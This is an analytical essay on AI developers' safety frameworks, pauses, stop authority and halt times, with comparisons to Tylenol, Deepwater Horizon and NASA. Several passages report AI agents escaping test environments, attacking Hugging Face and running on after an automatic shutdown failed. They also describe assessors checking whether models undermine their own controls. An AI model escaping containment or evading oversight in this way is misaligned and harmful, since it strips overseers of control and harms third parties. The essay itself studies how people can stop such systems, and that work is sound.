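The most famous example is Johnson & Johnson's response to the Tylenol poisonings. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died because someone had put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by one of the company's subsidiaries. The company stopped its advertising and at first withdrew particular batches. On 5 October, within a week of the first deaths, it recalled about 31 million bottles across the United States, worth more than $100 million. Tylenol returned to shops in November with three tamper-evident seals, and within a year it had regained most of its lost customers.

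In its haste, the company told reporters that it had no cyanide at its factories, then had to correct itself because a laboratory used some for testing. The error did little lasting damage, which supports Kwon's view that partial information is better than silence.

Johnson & Johnson was in an easier position than OpenAI or xAI, though. The poisoner was apparently an outsider, so the company could admit the danger without admitting fault, and its staff had good reason to unite. In 1982 the company added seals to the packaging, which was quicker to change than the capsules, but the seals did not fully work. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned capsule from a sealed package. The company stopped selling Tylenol capsules over the counter only after her death, when it switched to solid tablets, which are much harder to poison.

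The rocket study has limits too. Everybody can see that a launch has failed, engineers have detailed measurements of the flight, and the operator usually stops flying until it has found a cause. An AI developer, by contrast, may be able to dispute whether its model did any harm. The study also measured later performance, not decisions in the days after a failure, so it could miss an organisation that responded badly for a week and still became safer over the following years.

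Such improvements may not last. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied companies in the drug industry. After a serious error, a company focused more on safety, but over time its attention drifted back to other goals, such as innovation, and it became more prone to another serious error. This result is consistent with the rocket study, because organisations can learn a great deal from a failure and later stop acting on it.

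### Which view the pauses support

OpenAI's pauses partly support the view that scandals make a developer safer. The best evidence is the change in its response between June, when an alert about its agents did not stop a test, and September, when it shut down its most capable models over an incident that apparently did little harm. The attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly such an escape could end, so the shutdown was a reasonable response to new evidence. If pressure had only made OpenAI care about appearances, it would have had a strong motive to keep working and avoid admitting that its August measures had failed.

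The company was willing to spend money and time on the repairs, but it did not learn enough from Hugging Face to get them right. A scandal can persuade executives to stop, but it doesn't show engineers every weak point.

The delay in telling Australia fits the optimistic view less well, since it came when OpenAI was under more pressure to be open than ever before. OpenAI changed its notification rules after a prime minister complained publicly. The company seems to have learned about each kind of failure separately, after it happened, and xAI seems to have learned even less from its own failures.

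Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August, and that Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Before a share sale, a company has reason to avoid worrying investors with either a costly pause or another scandal, so OpenAI's decision to stop may not have been a sacrifice. But Anthropic did delay training in November without having had an incident of its own, which suggests that a developer can become more cautious before it has a disaster.

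KQED reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops. A pause over an equally small incident would be more informative in a year or two, when reporters have lost interest in Hugging Face and OpenAI would get no credit for stopping.

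## Setting release and pause rules in advance

A developer can make some decisions before a crisis by writing down what must be true before it releases a model and what will make it pause. The people who write these rules can decide how much risk to accept without the pressure of losing customers or answering reporters.

The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model. If a developer has agreed not to release a model until staff have shown that it passes certain tests, an engineer who is worried the night before a launch can point to a missing test instead of having to prove that a fault exists. Thiokol's engineers had no such protection on the eve of the Challenger launch.

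A written rule also makes departures easier to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that an explicit limit on risk gives outsiders something to compare later standards with. Inside the company, executives who might otherwise have drifted into shorter tests must decide to break a rule.

None of this works if people can waive the rule quietly, as Mulloy did with NASA's constraint on shuttle launches.

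### Rules that fit the last crisis

A fixed rule can be too rigid. The people who write it can plan only for crises they imagine, and staff frightened by a new crisis may follow the rule because it is familiar. For example, keeping a service down until its misuse filter works is usually sensible, but not if a hospital turns out to depend on the service.

Anthropic has found some of its own rules too rigid. Its framework originally required a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Anthropic has also stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need, which it calls "overly rigid", and instead asks what a developer would have to argue to show that the risk is low. That standard can adapt to surprises, but it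 is also easier to interpret loosely. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like, and a single developer's view might well change during a crisis.

The usual reply is to make the rule a default and add a recorded procedure for exceptions. American aviation has worked this way for decades. In an emergency that requires immediate action, a captain may depart from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. The captain doesn't need permission, because getting it would take too long, but knows that the Federal Aviation Administration can demand a written report afterwards.

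An AI developer can copy most of this. The main difference is that a captain shares the danger with the passengers and gains nothing by breaking a rule needlessly, whereas an executive who wants to launch a model early gains a lot. One person's judgement is therefore a weaker check on a launch than on an emergency landing. The report also has to come sooner than Anthropic's next Risk Report, which may be months away.

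### What must happen at a dangerous level

The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list dangerous capability levels but differ in what the company must do when a model reaches one. The table draws on METR's December 2025 comparison, the companies' own documents and, for Anthropic, the July 2026 version of its framework.

| Developer and level | Before release | During development |
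|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High": the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Appropriate security controls |
| OpenAI, "Critical": the model creates a new kind of threat without precedent | The same, to a higher standard | Safeguards whatever the release plans, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, "Critical Capability Level": the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation | An internal body must accept a safety case, meaning an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable | The same before large-scale internal use, if the model could greatly speed up AI research |
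| Anthropic, help with making known types of chemical or biological weapons | At least the current protections, including filters and controls on access | Security controls against theft of the model |
| Anthropic, "highly capable": the model could replace all of its research staff, or would greatly accelerate AI progress | A delay if needed, but only in certain competitive situations | The same |

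OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is, as written, the strictest of these, because it applies even if the company never plans to release the model. Google DeepMind puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, although its own staff judge whether they have met it. Anthropic now makes its firmest promises to delay only for models that could automate AI research.

All three leave a lot to judgement. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pauses, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. Stelling and colleagues measured written promises, so a company with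 a vague framework may still behave well. But a vague rule does little to help an engineer arguing with an executive, because both can claim to be following it.

A company that combined the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored 54%. Developers could therefore tighten their frameworks considerably by adopting commitments other developers have already made.

### When a rival goes ahead

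Each of the three companies has also written down that its own caution may depend on what others do.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's version is looser. The company wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones, but set out no procedure for deciding.

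Anthropic lists the situations in which it will delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases beyond these.

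A clause that lets a developer relax its safety rules after a rival releases a dangerous model has a reasonable basis, because a second such model may add less harm. Using it need not mean that pressure distorted the decision, since the same people agreed to the clause before they were under pressure.

But a rival's release triggers the clauses, so they loosen the rules just when executives most want to launch. Executives would have to judge the rival's safeguards in the first days, when they may know little more than what the rival has published. Anthropic's duty to delay ends when its leaders stop believing that they have a significant lead, and a competitor's good week can change that belief. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation is a better protection, as long as confirmation takes long enough for the panic to pass.

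Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let developers' standards weaken together. OpenAI's fourth condition limits this only a little. Suppose a careful developer's filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stops 60%. The careful developer could drop to 61% and still meet the condition, because its filter would be more protective than the rival's. Its filter would then let through 390 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, up from 50. The condition that overall risk must not rise would have to prevent this, and it is the hardest of the four to check.

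### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released a rewritten policy that replaced this commitment with the narrower promises about competitors (Anthropic, 2026).

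Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds the Risk Reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals. Anthropic will grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

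Constant competition explains the revision better than acute pressure does, though the timing could suggest otherwise. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the revision came during a dispute in which the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models because the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. But some people at Anthropic had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the stated reasons would have applied equally well without the dispute.

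In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for not pushing to make their voluntary promises law when they could have.

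Withdrawing a promise openly is better than keeping it on paper and breaking it during a crisis. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and it was easy to foresee in 2023 that rivals might not pause. Since Anthropic's board could approve the change, the promise bound the company only as long as its leaders wanted it to. The written rule did make the weakening visible, as its supporters would have predicted, and many people compared the two versions.

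An earlier, much smaller change is harder to judge. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, so that the standard no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which the few employees capable of theft would hardly affect. This is plausible, but when a company loosens a rule a week before the rule takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or has found that it can't comply.

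A waiting period before any loosening takes effect would make it easier to tell the two apart, because nobody could loosen a rule to suit a launch only days away. Anthropic's current policy has no such period. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

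### OpenAI holds back a large run

OpenAI first had to apply its rule for Critical models in August 2026, 16 months after publishing it. The early results for Astra were inconclusive, but OpenAI stopped work without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. This left the burden of proof with the people who wanted to continue.

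Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that some training and testing of Astra met the stricter standards and continued, but a significant number of jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it tried smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. In September it released Astra with stronger safeguards, as the framework permits.

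This is the best evidence so far that a developer can keep to a written rule under pressure, because OpenAI accepted a real setback by stopping the work while the attack on Hugging Face was still in the news. But it is difficult to credit the rule alone, because the attack had just embarrassed OpenAI, which might have stopped anyway. The framework was also incomplete. It required safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI had to work out most of them in August and did not publish how much evidence of alignment would be enough to end the hold.

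Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdowns at AI developers that summer a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI seems to partly agree. In September it said it was working on a framework to codify its proposed safety documentation for training runs. It still calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models than about aircraft.

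### Six weeks and fourteen days

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from that month to January. It had decided that these models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Lotz reports that Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary. The company's framework did not require the delay, and the company had withdrawn its promise to pause nine months earlier. The decision is reassuring about its leaders' priorities, but a rival or a regulator could not have predicted it from the policy.

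A delay is also hard to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was using its computers for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. An embedded assessor could settle the question by comparing the new schedule with the one Anthropic had before the decision.

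Anthropic's second measure looks more like a rule. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Outsiders with access can easily check compliance using dates and computer logs. Executives don't have to judge how dangerous the model is, which leaves less room for pressure to distort the decision, although they could still argue about whether a model "advances the frontier". Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. It will be tested when a competitor releases a better model and two weeks of faster research seem very valuable.

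In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much the two measures would slow AI down. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the progress happens anyway because Anthropic continues its research during the delay. The 14-day wait would have more effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

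The estimates are uncertain and measure only speed. The six-week delay could be worthwhile for security and alignment even if it slowed nothing down. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the same two milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The AI Futures Project wants a longer wait and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) regards a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, but hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

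### When a published rule becomes a legal duty

GovAI notes that California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both build on the frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its own rules during a crisis.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The company can still weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine is small compared with the cost of waiting. In the example from the section on competitors, a rival's release raises the cost of a week's delay to $30 million, so a company that cared only about money would pay the fine and launch. The prospect of a public case may deter executives more than the fine does. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear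 what counts as a violation.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. According to METR, they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company should always have set the next level before its model gets there. The penalties are much larger than California's. The Act allows fines on developers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, that would be as much as $600 million.

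Both laws apply to the document a company designates for compliance, which need not be its best-known one. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices the law does not require. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer might therefore drop a voluntary promise without breaking the framework it must legally follow.

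OpenAI's legal document does contain firm rules. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, the company does not deploy it without further safeguards. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its justification and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Listing these conditions could be very useful in a crisis, because if one occurred, staff would not need to persuade anyone that the decision should be reconsidered.

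Legally enforceable commitments also give developers a reason to use vaguer wording. A lawyer who expects a fine for every broken promise will prefer "as appropriate" to "within 24 hours". An exception procedure can address this problem. If the published framework allows departures that two named people approve and record, a company can legally depart from the default in an emergency, but it breaks the law if it skips the record.

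### One rule in three crises

Suppose a developer adopts this rule in a quiet month:

1. A model may serve outside users only if staff have completed two weeks of listed safety tests on it and its misuse filter is working.
2. The safety lead and one executive can together allow an exception. They must write down what they are allowing and why.
3. An exception lasts for at most 72 hours, and the board hears of it within a day.
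4. Changes that loosen the rule take effect after 60 days. Changes that tighten it take effect immediately.

In the hospital outage described earlier, the service stays down by default. The safety lead and an executive allow identified business customers back for three hours, record the exception, and tell the board in the morning. The rule works well here because somebody has to phone the safety lead before anyone restores access for everybody.

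The rule fails if the safety lead is asleep and nobody else can approve the exception, because the hospital then waits needlessly. The developer should name deputies, and could approve the business-only service in advance. The word "working" is also too vague. The filter might run on seven of eight servers, and a tired engineer could honestly call that working. A better rule would require the filter to block a set of sample requests on every server.

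A rival's release gives the developer a reason to reconsider the two-week requirement. The next table uses the earlier figures: a 5% chance of a severe fault, $1.5 billion of harm if the developer releases a faulty model, and tests that find 60% of the remaining faults each week. It adds the cost of delay to the average harm from faults that the tests miss, and ignores the time needed for repairs.

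| Testing before release | Total cost if a week's delay costs $10 million | Total cost if it costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $75 million |
| One week | $40 million | $60 million |
| Two weeks, as the rule requires | $32 million | $72 million |

Two weeks of testing was the right choice when the developer wrote the rule. After the rival's release, one week is better, and sticking to the rule wastes $12 million. If executives were free to choose and would pick either one week or none, the fixed rule would do better on average only if pressure made them skip the tests more than 80% of the time. This is a serious point against fixed rules, but it depends on an estimate of harm that nobody can make precisely. If a faulty model would do $3 billion of harm, two weeks is the best choice even at the higher cost of delay, and executives who want to launch have a strong reason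 to prefer the lower estimate.

The exception procedure's 72-hour limit suits a bypassed filter but makes little sense for a launch. The safety lead and an executive could agree to drop the second week of tests and record their figures, but by the third day customers would be using the model, and the two signatories would be tempted to find a reason to leave it available. Launches need a different kind of exception, such as release to a small group of customers while staff finish those tests.

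A scandal could expose a flaw in the rule that its writers would probably not have noticed. Suppose the developer's agents escape from a test environment and attack another company. The rule covers only models that serve outside users, so staff could go on testing the agents without breaking it. The executives quickly add a ban on all tests in which agents can run code. Because the ban tightens the rule, it takes effect at once. A week later, they realise that it has also stopped the safety team from testing its repairs. Lifting the ban counts as loosening the rule, so the ban stays in force for another 60 days unless the safety lead and an executive keep approving three-day exceptions.

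The developer could repair this by making any restriction adopted during a crisis expire after two weeks unless someone makes a new case for it. It could also add a general clause that, after a serious incident of a kind the rule does not mention, suspends the work involved until staff have argued in writing that it is safe to resume. The clause would rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to resume after an unforeseen event, but it would also give executives a strong reason to decide that the incident was not serious.

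## Giving someone the power to stop

Executives may be reluctant to call an incident serious, so a developer can also give someone else stop authority. This is the recognised power to halt a release, a training run or a service without first getting the agreement of those who want to continue.

Suppose a developer gives this power to its head of safety. If the chief executive sets her budget and can dismiss her, she will think about that before she stops the chief executive's launch. If she can halt releases but not internal tests, she could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If she has to convene a committee first, an agent that works in seconds may finish before the committee meets. And if the chief executive can overrule her by phone, she can delay a launch only briefly.

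Someone must be able to overrule the person with the power to stop, because she may be wrong, and a needless halt could cut off a hospital that relies on the system. The developer can make overruling her slower than stopping. For example, she might be able to halt a run immediately on her own, while restarting it against her advice requires a written decision by a board committee.

### One holder or many

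Threat-rigidity theory predicts that control moves upwards in a crisis. The evidence for this is weak, but there is better evidence that junior people defer more under stress. Either tendency would weaken a stop authority given to all staff, because an engineer who would normally halt a run may wait for the chief executive to speak in a crisis. A single named holder with some standing of her own is less likely to wait, but her attention can also narrow under stress, and she may be unavailable.

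When more people have the power to stop a run, they are more likely to stop a dangerous one, but also a harmless one. Suppose 20 people are watching a dangerous run, and each independently has a 10% chance of noticing the danger and stopping the run. The chance that at least one of them stops it is 88%. But if each person also has a 1% chance of stopping a harmless run by mistake, together they will stop 18% of harmless runs. A developer can tolerate that if a stopped run restarts within the hour, but would struggle to if each stop delays the run by a week.

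False alarms cause little disruption in Toyota's factories. Any worker can pull a cord that summons a team leader, and the line stops only if they cannot solve the problem before the car leaves that section.

The 88% figure also depends on the 20 people judging independently. If they all accept one colleague's reassuring explanation, having 20 people is little better than having one.

### Deepwater Horizon

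On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, expected every worker aboard to stop any job that seemed unsafe, but nobody stopped work on the well in time.

The presidential commission on the oil spill reported in January 2011 that the crew had misread a test that evening. To check whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out, the crew lowered the pressure in the well to see if it would stay low. It kept rising again, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe, which meant the well was leaking.

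The reading puzzled some of those present, who discussed it at length. According to surviving witnesses, one of the rig's supervisors attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. Every industry expert the commission consulted dismissed this explanation. The crew then checked a different pipe, saw no flow from it, and accepted the test as a pass. Neither the regulator nor the two companies had a standard procedure for running the test or interpreting the result, and BP's managers on the rig did not have to phone engineers on shore before accepting it.

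The offshore regulator's investigation listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. That is true but explains little, because the workers had the authority to stop and saw no reason to use it once they had accepted the explanation about bladders. A written rule to halt and call shore about any unexplained pressure would have helped more, because a puzzled driller could have pointed to the gauge without having to refute that explanation.

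Fear and haste may also have contributed. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members felt some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the reviewers considered the rig relatively strong on safety management. The well was about six weeks behind schedule. The commission noted that many of the risky decisions saved time and money, but did not establish that anyone made them for that reason.

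The emergency controls also worked badly. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that its general alarm would not sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. After the explosion, an engineer went to the bridge to disconnect the rig from the well, and the captain told him to calm down because they were not disconnecting. The engineer pressed the button anyway, but the rig stayed attached. Command passed between the captain and a drilling manager depending on what the rig was doing, and the Coast Guard criticised this arrangement because it could confuse people about who was in charge.

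### NASA's technical authority

After the Columbia accident, NASA gave a small number of specialists the power to say no. CAIB had found that programmes funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. It recommended an independent technical authority that would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that the shuttle was ready to launch, and be the only body able to waive a technical requirement. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Before Challenger, Mulloy had been able to waive a launch constraint on his own boosters, but under this plan he would have needed the authority's approval.

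NASA first placed the authority under its chief engineer. In 2006 it delegated more of the work to engineering and safety officials at its field centres, whose funding and reporting lines were meant to stay separate from the programmes. If a programme manager and one of these officials disagree, each can take the dispute up a separate chain of command, and NASA's administrator can settle it. The officials can therefore force a dispute to a higher level but cannot make the final decision.

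That June, the agency's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared the shuttle Discovery "no-go" because foam might still break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that foam damage would endanger the vehicle more than the crew, who could wait on the space station for rescue, and that a delay would cause worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on the record but did not appeal, since they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery flew safely in July.

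The safe landing does not show that Griffin was right, any more than 24 successful flights showed that Challenger would be safe. But the arrangement was useful because Griffin knew about the objection, had to answer it, and took responsibility under his own name. The officials who gave final approval to launch Challenger never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

Later reviews raised doubts about the authority's independence. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials who held technical authority in NASA's new human space exploration programmes also had programme duties, and so had to balance safety against cost and schedule. It recommended that NASA separate the two roles, as CAIB had recommended 14 years earlier.

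Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues had warned in a 2005 risk analysis for NASA that the agency's technical authority could decline. They ran a computer simulation of the authority many times with different assumptions. In about three quarters of the runs it kept risk down for a long period, and in the rest it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. The simulation illustrates a plausible mechanism, in which a few years without an accident make the people who say no seem less necessary, but it cannot establish how likely a collapse was.

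### Boards with the power to stop

OpenAI's board had as much formal power in November 2023 as a board can have. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company, and it had no fiduciary duty to investors. On 17 November, four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a signed letter to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

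The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 was not a test of a safety halt. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors gave staff almost no explanation, so even employees who might have supported them had little basis for doing so. Many employees also expected to profit from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

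Still, the case shows a limit on any stop authority inside a company. Nobody can run an AI developer without its researchers, so researchers who threaten to leave can overrule a board that can dismiss everyone above them. A two-week pause in a run to test a repair threatens nobody's job or shares, and a director who orders one for a specific reason has a much better chance of winning support than one who removes a popular chief executive. But a halt that would cost employees money could prompt them to threaten to leave, as employees did in 2023.

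The Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety decisions at OpenAI, can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Altman was a member when the committee began in May 2024 but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the committee is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and oversees decisions about research, internal use and public release.

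On paper, the committee has real authority to stop a release, and its members are harder for the chief executive to dismiss than an employee would be. They still face financial pressure, because the Foundation held about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring and gains when OpenAI does. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release. If it never has, managers may be correcting problems before the committee has to act, or the committee may be reluctant to act.

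Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, was designed to choose a majority of the board, which could replace a chief executive who ignored a danger. That power may influence a chief executive's priorities over several years, but replacing people is far too slow to stop a training run. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could overrule the trust without a staff revolt.

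Both boards are better suited to crises that leave days for a decision, such as a scandal or a competitor's release, than to an outage or an escaping agent. They also depend on managers to tell them when there is something to stop.

### Assessors without a veto

Embedded assessors could tell a board what its managers leave out. They are not employees, so they should have less to fear from contradicting an executive. But they cannot stop training or a release themselves, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given them a veto.

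Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company cannot block their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, and no such regulator backs METR.

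OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

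Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He considers Goodfire's role close to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

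The limits on publication matter most for a crisis. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and readers will at least know that something is missing. But a worried engineer's remark is often the first sign of trouble, and these terms make that kind of evidence the hardest to use. Staff may also be wary of talking after OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed researchers over contact with METR.

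According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it also means that publication cannot slow or stop a decision that the company will make within hours.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A veto would be one remedy, but there are good arguments against giving one to a small nonprofit. It would lose nothing from a needless halt and take most of the blame for failing to order a necessary one, so it would probably halt work too often. A more modest power, similar to that of NASA's officials, would let an assessor who sees a serious danger take it straight to the board's safety committee.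 Work would then pause until a director had answered in writing, which would prevent the director from later claiming ignorance. The pause might last a day, which would cost little for most training runs.

Short contracts weaken even this, because an assessor whose pilot ends in six weeks may hope the developer will renew it.

### From alert to halt

Much of this argument concerns intentions and incentives, which are hard to measure. A developer can more easily measure the speed of a stop by timing the intervals from the start of a dangerous activity to the alert, from the alert to the order to stop, and from the order to the halt.

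OpenAI's August rule sets a time limit for the second of these steps. When a serious alert arrives, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, and staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. Much like Toyota's cord, the rule stops the work only if they cannot settle the matter in time.

The incident on 20 September that led to the company's second pause tested the system. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have stopped the run, but it failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the alert was the most serious kind, as an escape to the internet presumably would be, staff exceeded their own time limit by about two hours.

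Monitoring worked quickly, so most of the delay came afterwards. The failed shutdown explains why the run did not stop by itself, but not why people took so long to stop it. 罗 (2026), in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, reports that staff were for a time confused about whether to pause. OpenAI's August rule gave the duty to three teams together, so each may have left it to the others. This is a guess, but OpenAI's internal messages could confirm it. There is little sign that anyone resisted a halt to protect the run, so the episode is better evidence of poor preparation than of distortion by crisis pressure.

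OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞 explains that the system denies the model permission to produce more output, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay, which comes from stored permissions that take a little while to expire.

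The 35 seconds cover only the last step. The table combines them with the other figures.

| | 20 September 2026 | New system, if staff use their full 30 minutes | New system, if the alert triggers the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to alert | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| From alert to order | About 2.5 hours, including the halt | 30 minutes | None |
| From order to halt | Included above | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
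| Total | About 2 hours 45 minutes | About 46 minutes | About 16 minutes |

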